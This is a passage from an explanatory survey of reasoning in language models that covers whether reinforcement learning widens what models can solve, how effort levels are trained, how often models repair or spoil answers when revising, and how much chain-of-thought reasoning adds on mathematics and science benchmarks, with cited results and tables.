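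In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

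They also measured the base model's perplexity on chains written by its trained version. These chains were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical ones, which suggests it could have written them. But this test used only two problems, so it's much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing may help base models more, because their answers vary more. Yue and colleagues read the chains for AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and found a valid chain for five of the six clear cases. The base models also caught up in programming, where the results are more convincing because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

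By contrast, a model trained to imitate chains written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every k in this comparison. Imitation can teach a model methods it would never have found by sampling.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, reported that it did, and that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed on despite extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training mostly reinforces solutions that are already likely, which can narrow the range of problems the model can solve. Prolonged training then shifts probability towards less likely solutions and can widen that range.

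*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a clearer counterexample, using a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved in repeated attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would have produced only zero-advantage groups, because every attempt would have failed. Training therefore began with partial credit for each test a program passed. Once the model produced complete solutions, though in less than 1% of attempts, training could switch to rewarding only those. After a long plateau, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 points. Reinforcement learning can thus teach a model to solve problems it could not solve by repeated sampling, at least when the reward can guide it before it finds a complete solution.

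In 2026, Cai and colleagues studied when such gains occur. They sampled 256 solutions per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of those problems, and trained the model on the teacher's solutions before the usual reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the new ability may have come from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

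According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), earlier work found real gains mainly where pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models fail to learn some problems even though some of their attempts succeed and earn a reward.

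Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which of a trained model's choices account for its gain over the base model. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token, and the base model wrote everything else. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

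A larger run compared many attempts per problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows repeat Yue and colleagues' result: at 256 attempts, the trained model no longer beats the base model. But the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model, so the trained model had learned useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, which may be because its solutions are less varied. The hybrid's lead over the base model was within the margin of error, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never write.

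The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a large enough gain in reliability amounts to a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct decisions in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake. A model that gets each decision right 80% of the time solves the problem in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each right 98% of the time solves it in 67%. With 100 decisions, the first model succeeds in about 2 of every 10 billion attempts and the second in 13%. No practical amount of sampling would then find a correct solution from the first model, even though it usually gets each step right.

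The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on small models mainly improve reliability. It doesn't support the claim that reinforcement learning in general can't go beyond the base model's abilities. Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they also provide little evidence about the largest training runs.

### Training levels of reasoning effort

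Rewarding a model only for right answers gives it no incentive to be brief. R1 still learned, to some extent, to match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. But it wrote too much on simple questions, and users had no setting to shorten its reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published how it trains its effort levels, so most of what is known about this training comes from the technical reports of models with published weights, which Raschka compares.

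A direct method is to charge for tokens. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, receives an effort value e between 0 and 1 in its prompt. The company hasn't published its exact reward, but Raschka suggests a form like this:

reward = correctness - λ(e) × number of tokens

The penalty per token, λ(e), is high at low effort and low at high effort. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct chain of 12,000 tokens ends up with -0.2 and a wrong chain of 1,000 tokens with -0.1, so training favors giving up early. If the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards are 0.88 and -0.01, so training favors the long solution.

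A length penalty also makes groups with only right answers useful for training. Suppose four correct chains have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and GRPO's formula gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under GRPO, even a small penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards shorter chains on problems it always solves.

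Other developers limit response length. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI estimates a token budget for each problem. On simple checkable tasks, a response that exceeds the budget receives a reward of -1, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. The company first trained a version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to get versions for high and low effort. It trained these three versions separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, producing nine specialist models.

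Moonshot then combined the nine specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on that text. DeepSeek V4 was also made by combining specialists this way. Each of its reasoning modes has its own length limit and length penalty, and the maximum-effort mode adds an instruction to the prompt.

A model trained under a fixed token budget can lose the ability to benefit from longer reasoning, according to the report on the earlier Kimi K2.5. Moonshot therefore alternated between training phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model already solved often enough. In a test on another Kimi model, this method cut the number of tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark results.

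Models that can turn reasoning on or off learn to do so mainly by imitating examples. After Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning, its developers trained it on a mixture of examples with full chains of thought and examples with an empty reasoning section followed by a short answer. This is why inserting an empty reasoning section switches off its reasoning.

Software can also stop a chain at a chosen number of tokens by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model must answer from an unfinished chain. Nvidia prepared Nemotron 3 Ultra for this by cutting training chains at random points and keeping the original final answers. Qwen3 could answer from unfinished chains without such examples, apparently as a side effect of learning to answer both with and without reasoning.

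## How models check and revise their own reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero checked and reconsidered its steps more often as training went on, without any direct reward for doing so. More revision doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, though, because a model can also abandon a right answer when it reconsiders its work.

### Correcting a text that can't be erased

In the number game Countdown, players add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target. In the invented trace below, a model tries to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once.

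| Line | Text | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 + 4 = 34, 34 - 3 = 31, 31 + 25 = 56. | Tries a first combination |
| 2 | The target is 32, so 56 is too high. | Checks the result |
| 3 | Go back to 34. 34 - 25 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27. No. | Backtracks, then checks again |
| 4 | Start over. 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Restarts and sets a subgoal |
| 5 | 30 - 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 7. | Works on the subgoal but makes an error |
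| 6 | Wait, 5 + 3 is 8, not 7. | Checks and corrects |
| 7 | 8 × 4 = 32. | Continues from the corrected number |

Checking means comparing a result with something it has to satisfy, such as the target in line 2 or the rules of arithmetic in line 6. Backtracking means dropping part of the work and continuing from an earlier point, as in line 3, which keeps the 34 from line 1 and drops the rest. Restarting means dropping everything and going back to the question. A subgoal is an intermediate result to aim for, here the 8 that makes the last multiplication work.

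None of this removes anything from the text or the cache. After line 6, the chain contains two values for the same sum, and the model has to retrieve the 8 rather than the 7 whenever it uses that sum, as in line 7.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into three parts: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. The model does all three at once in line 6, but in line 2 it only detects a failure and still has to find a better combination. A model can also write a word such as "wait" without doing any of the three.

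### Which behaviours help a model learn

The same reinforcement learning can improve one model much more than another of the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after about 30 training steps Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama. Before training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues argue that these behaviours gave Qwen an advantage, because reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful chains.

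To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display particular behaviours, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as the solutions displayed the behaviours. Fine-tuning on empty chains, or on placeholder tokens of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help.

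Backtracking and checking seem to have mattered most. When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened these two and weakened the others. But every set of prepared solutions that showed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show how much checking or setting subgoals would help without it. Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well, since a player can solve it by trying one combination after another.

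In a broader version of the experiment, the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on rewritten mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours. This also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, though the final test was still Countdown. Pages with few of the behaviours did not have this effect.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried combinations until one was right. A model can therefore keep checking its results after it stops writing the words that signal checking, and counting those words would not detect this.

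### When revision pays

Suppose a model's first attempt is right with probability a. Revision then spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, which gives

new accuracy = a(1 - h) + (1 - a)r

With a = 0.6 and r = 0.25, spoiling 5% of the right answers gives 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67, so revision helps. Spoiling 20% of them gives 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, so the model would have done better to keep its first answers. Rearranging the formula shows that revision raises accuracy only if

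a < r / (r + h)

The more accurate a model already is, the fewer of its right answers it can change to wrong ones during revision without lowering its overall accuracy. If revision fixes a quarter of its errors, a model with 60% accuracy stays at 60% when it also changes about 17% of its right answers to wrong ones. For a model with 90% accuracy, that figure is just under 3%.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures the same two rates and cites Liu and Meng, who use them to model repeated revision. If the rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach r / (r + h) regardless of its starting value. In the example above, this limit is 83% for the careful reviser and 56% for the careless one.

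Revision can raise a weak model's accuracy even if it spoils many right answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and then answer again with an added line telling it to reconsider. Over 320,000 of these trials, which used versions of the model from different stages of training, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, so the repair rate r and the spoiling rate h were both about 0.23. When the two rates are equal, revision helps any model that starts below 50%. A model that started at 60% with these rates would fall to about 55%.

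Models that correct themselves often do not necessarily correct themselves well. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods made models correct themselves often on GSM8K and MATH but left them less accurate than other methods did.

### Reviewing a finished answer

In 2023, models generally failed to correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again with the review in the prompt. One of the tests was CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

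| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

For the last column, Huang and colleagues stopped the reviews as soon as the model had the right answer, which sets h to zero. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction under this condition. Without this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

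Even the gains from guided revision come partly from ruling out wrong options. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model told that its answer was wrong could correct half of its errors by guessing twice among the other four, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

Revision also uses computation that a model could use for independent attempts instead. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's GSM8K solutions over two rounds, they produced nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts gave 88.2%.

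These models had no training in long chains of thought, and they reviewed their answers only because they were prompted to. The prompt may also have caused some of the errors, since asking a model to look for problems can lead it to change its answer.

### Recovering within a chain

Reasoning-trained models revise their reasoning without being asked, before they give a final answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) compared models of this kind ("thinking" models) with models trained mainly to follow instructions ("instruct" models), using 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each response, along with failures such as invalid inferences and skipped steps. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55% of the thinking models' responses, depending on the test, and in 3 to 15% of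 the instruct models' responses.

The recovery rate is the share of right answers among responses with at least one labelled failure.

| Test | Content | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Picture puzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions in 14 fields | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
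| MMMU | Knowledge questions with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical arguments | 11.1% | 24.5% |

On the first three tests, thinking models recovered more than twice as often as instruct models. On MathVista and MMMU, the two kinds recovered about equally often, but thinking models made fewer logical errors to begin with. On LogiQA2, instruct models recovered more often and were more accurate overall, at 58.4% compared with 54.1%. The instruct models took more shortcuts, which often worked because quickly recognising the form of an argument helps on this test.

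Unlike r, the recovery rate doesn't compare an earlier answer with a later one, and a response can count as recovered even if the model never detected a mistake. For example, lucky guesses, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning, are labelled as failures, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have been more likely to flag failures in responses that ended with a wrong answer.

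Other results from the study link recovery to revision more directly. Among responses with a failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. Nyandwi and colleagues also generated eight chains for each of 250 MATH-500 problems with a small Qwen3 thinking model. Chains with self-correction were right 27 points more often than chains for the same problem without it. In the instruct version, the difference was only 8 points. Problem difficulty can't explain these differences, because the chains compared were for the same problem, but chains that were already going well may be more likely both to include self-correction and to reach the right answer.

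Expressing doubt without correcting anything didn't help. Responses that expressed uncertainty were wrong more often, and telling the Qwen3 model to express doubt at every step lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 80.2%.

Models can also learn these behaviours without reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, an open model family, a version trained only to imitate long chains of thought corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for a version trained only to imitate ordinary responses.

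*AhaPro* (2026), a set of Chinese picture puzzles, provides direct estimates of r and h within a chain for more recent models. It compares the first answer a model prefers in its reasoning with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max repaired 23 of 101 wrong answers and spoiled 6 of 101 right ones, so r was 0.23, h was 0.06, and accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired 20 of 203 wrong answers, spoiled 4 right ones and gained 5.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nothing once the researchers left out a correction from one phrase to a nearly identical one. Some current models can thus improve their answers without outside feedback, which the models of 2023 could not do, but the benefit varies widely.

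### Inserted thoughts and borrowed chains

Natural errors are hard to study because they occur mostly on hard problems. Researchers can instead place a bad passage in the chain and let the model continue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used four kinds of passage:

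- empty rambling that contains nothing about the problem
- reasoning about an entirely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question

When the researchers showed a model the question and one of these passages and asked whether the passage was helpful, most models recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful but found wrong solutions much harder to spot. Yet when the researchers inserted the passages into the models' own reasoning, all the models became less accurate, in the worst case losing 92% of their original accuracy. Reasoning about a different question was one of the most damaging kinds to insert, even though the large models recognised it almost perfectly.

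Larger models recovered less well from short insertions. When the inserted passage was only the first tenth of a chain of thought about another question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on this test. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In another 9, it returned to the right question only in the response after the reasoning, and the other 5 were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the inserted topic. In nearly all the failures, the model appeared to reconsider at least once, but it was checking details of the wrong problem.

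Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. Many of these passages ended with a final answer, where a solution would normally stop, so recovering from them is harder than recovering from an ordinary slip in the middle of a calculation.

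Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used real chains instead. They cut a model's chain off partway through and had the model answer at once. If the answer was wrong, they gave the partial chain to a second model, usually a stronger one. The second model either answered immediately or continued the reasoning first. The table gives the range across pairs of Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond.

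| Part of the chain handed over | Second model | Gives the right answer | Repeats the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | Answers at once | 21-34% | 28-51% |
| First 20% | Continues reasoning | 43-68% | 15-33% |
| First 80% | Answers at once | 16-25% | 50-66% |
| First 80% | Continues reasoning | 26-50% | 30-57% |

On GPQA Diamond's four-option questions, a model that answered immediately did little better than guessing, and often did worse when shown most of the chain. Further reasoning helped a great deal, which suggests that recovery requires more written steps, not just a stronger model.

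Recovery was less common with longer partial chains, only partly because a long wrong chain is more misleading. After 20% of a chain, the first model may not have got far enough to answer correctly, even if it has made no mistake. The questions it still gets wrong after 80% are harder on average, so the second model would also do worse on them from scratch.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. On 7 to 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions, the models answered correctly without reasoning but wrongly after the full chain. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so this share overstates how often reasoning made a model miss a question it could otherwise answer reliably.

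### Why most reflection confirms the first answer

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have stated it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 chains per model. The study used a language model to find each possible final answer in a chain, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of the passages between successive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

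That 2% also isn't r, the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, because most of the passages followed a right answer and had nothing to correct. Corrections can be rare overall and still fix a fair share of the errors. Suppose a model's first answer is right 85% of the time, and reflection corrects a fifth of the wrong answers and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy then rises by 3 points, within the range Kang and colleagues found, although 97% of chains contain no correction.

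The count also leaves out all revision before the first complete answer. If a model working on the egg problem writes 3 + 4 = 6, corrects this to 7 and then arrives at 18, it has recovered from an error, but its first answer is right and any later check only confirms it. Nyandwi and colleagues count errors anywhere in the chain, so they would count this as a recovery. In chains from thinking models, they found that self-correction and three other behaviours first appeared about a third of the way through on average, well before the model settled on an answer. The two studies are compatible because models may do much of their useful revision before their first answer and mostly repeat themselves afterwards.

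d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report results that are harder to reconcile with this picture. They used GPT-4o to search more than a million chains, mostly from small models they had trained themselves, for places where the model switched strategies. It found switches in only 6.3% of chains. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, chains with a switch were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest.

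Much of this gap comes from mixing different tasks. About 83% of the chains with a change came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points when the researchers compared chains for the same problem. The remaining gap may exist because the changes did harm, or because the model changed strategy when an attempt was already failing.

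Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite association, but they counted any revised step or claim as self-correction, not just a new strategy. Their models had also learned to write long chains of thought, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 31% to 35% on mathematics over its whole training. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about models with extensive reasoning training.

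Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on reflection teaches models to correct themselves. They fine-tuned two models on correct chains cut at different points, from just after the first answer to just after the sixth. Models trained on the chains with the most reflection were about 4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the chains with the least, but almost all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. Including more examples of successful corrections in the training data did not change how often the models corrected a wrong answer.

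Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The gains in first answers may come partly from better revision before the model gives its first answer, because this method can't distinguish such revision from getting the steps right the first time.

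## How much accuracy the extra steps add in mathematics and science

Published gains from chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics tests range from less than 3 percentage points to more than 60. Much of this spread exists because researchers make three different comparisons and often call each result the effect of reasoning.

| Comparison | What changes | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted chain against direct answer | The prompt | The effect of writing steps, if the model really answers directly when asked to |
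| Reasoning-trained model against its predecessor | The training, the length of the chains and sometimes other things | The combined effect of these changes |
| High against low effort | The length of the reasoning, with the same weights | The effect of further steps in a model that already writes some |

When researchers compare a reasoning-trained model with its predecessor, both models usually write steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already did so by default on reasoning problems. The newer model's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show how it would do without writing steps.

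### Prompted steps in early models

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt alone, by adding written reasoning to its solved examples. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Chain of thought improved accuracy more on problems that needed more steps. On word problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with it. On a set of multi-step problems, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. When the researchers passed the equations in PaLM's chains to a calculator, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its remaining errors were in working out what to calculate.

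Sprague and colleagues then covered a much wider range of tasks by collecting 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or finding paths through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

In their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, Sprague and colleagues found similar results, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. They also examined planning a solution separately from carrying it out. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and models did better still when they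 wrote a formal plan and a symbolic solver carried it out.

### What a request for steps adds now

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt now improves accuracy much less for models trained on written solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the phrase on GSM8K with three small models from 2024.

| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
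|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Worked examples tripled the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM, but Mathstral scored about 10 points lower with them than without them. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model like Mathstral by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. The steps themselves still matter despite the small gains in the third column, because Mathstral writes them without being asked, and the scores for the problem alone already include most of their benefit.

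Asking for the answer alone doesn't solve this problem, because many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the beginning of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for steps.

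One study tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these contained a real reasoning step. When the instruction forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Models also wrote long answers more often on questions that were hard for other models.

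The effect on the measured gain follows from a simple model. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chains and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

accuracy of requested answers = wC + (1 - w)F

measured gain = C - [wC + (1 - w)F] = (1 - w)(C - F)

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, prompting it for steps raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers but by only 2.7 over requested ones. It wrote long answers to 79% of the requests, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the actual 2.7.

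Models that answer directly when asked can still gain a lot from reasoning. On GSM8K, the third of models that benefited most scored an average of 69 points higher with reasoning than when asked to answer directly. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more. Of 20 earlier comparisons that Ariel and colleagues checked, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer. This problem probably affects Wei and colleagues' figures less, because their prompts included examples with only answers. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five such examples reduced the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

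Forced answers also have a weakness, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself disturb some models. The 16.0-point gain comes from ordinary written steps, with the reasoning mode off. The full difference in a reasoning model can be much larger. On Greenblatt's competition problems, described earlier, written reasoning doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5.

### A reasoning-trained model and its predecessor

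OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and compared it with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The table shows accuracy for a single attempt per question, with o1 at its maximum setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 |
| Physics questions in GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
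| Chemistry questions | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

The extra steps add more accuracy in physics than in biology, which is consistent with the meta-analysis, since physics questions tend to need more calculation. Biology is the smallest group in GPQA Diamond, so its figure is the least certain.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain on AIME. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below a single attempt by o1. But o1 was trained to use its chain of thought and also writes longer chains than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of length.

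Epoch AI tried to express this kind of gain as an amount of pretraining compute, about a year after o1 appeared. More pretraining compute usually means higher benchmark scores, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve f that predicts a model's score from its compute, using earlier models from the same company. They then read the curve backwards to find how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match the reasoning model, and divided this by what the predecessor had used:

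compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / compute of the predecessor

The result was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The range is wide because each curve is based on only a few models, some of which may have seen the test questions in training. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score also means a large difference in compute. The pairs are partly guesses, since o3 could have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The method also ignores other improvements in pretraining, and Epoch AI expects this omission to make the estimate too low.

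Researchers could roughly separate the gain from reasoning training and the gain from longer thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users could switch its extended thinking on and off. If the model was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, as Epoch AI assumed, the two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 for each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain attributed to training may come from longer chains.

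### High and low effort in one model

Effort settings avoid most of these problems, because the weights stay the same. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores at three effort levels for two open models from OpenAI, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. The models did not use tools such as a code interpreter for these scores.

| Test and model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
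| AIME 2025, 120b | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025, 20b | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, 120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, 20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, 120b | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| MMLU, 20b | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the larger model's error rate from 49.6% to 7.5% on AIME, but only from 32.9% to 19.9% on GPQA Diamond. At high effort, the smaller model came within a point of the larger one on AIME but was 8.6 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Longer reasoning seems to make up for a smaller network more easily in competition mathematics than in science, where some questions depend on knowledge that the extra steps can't supply.

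Tools can provide some of the same gains as extra reasoning steps. At low reasoning effort, they raised the larger model's AIME score from 50.4% to 72.9% but its GPQA Diamond score by only one percentage point. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chains of thought mainly help models carry out calculations.

OpenAI also plotted accuracy against the combined length of chain and answer. The length axis has marks from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens for AIME and up to 32,000 for GPQA Diamond, each double the one before. A straight line on this plot would mean that each doubling of length adds the same amount of accuracy, so each equal gain would take more additional tokens than the last.

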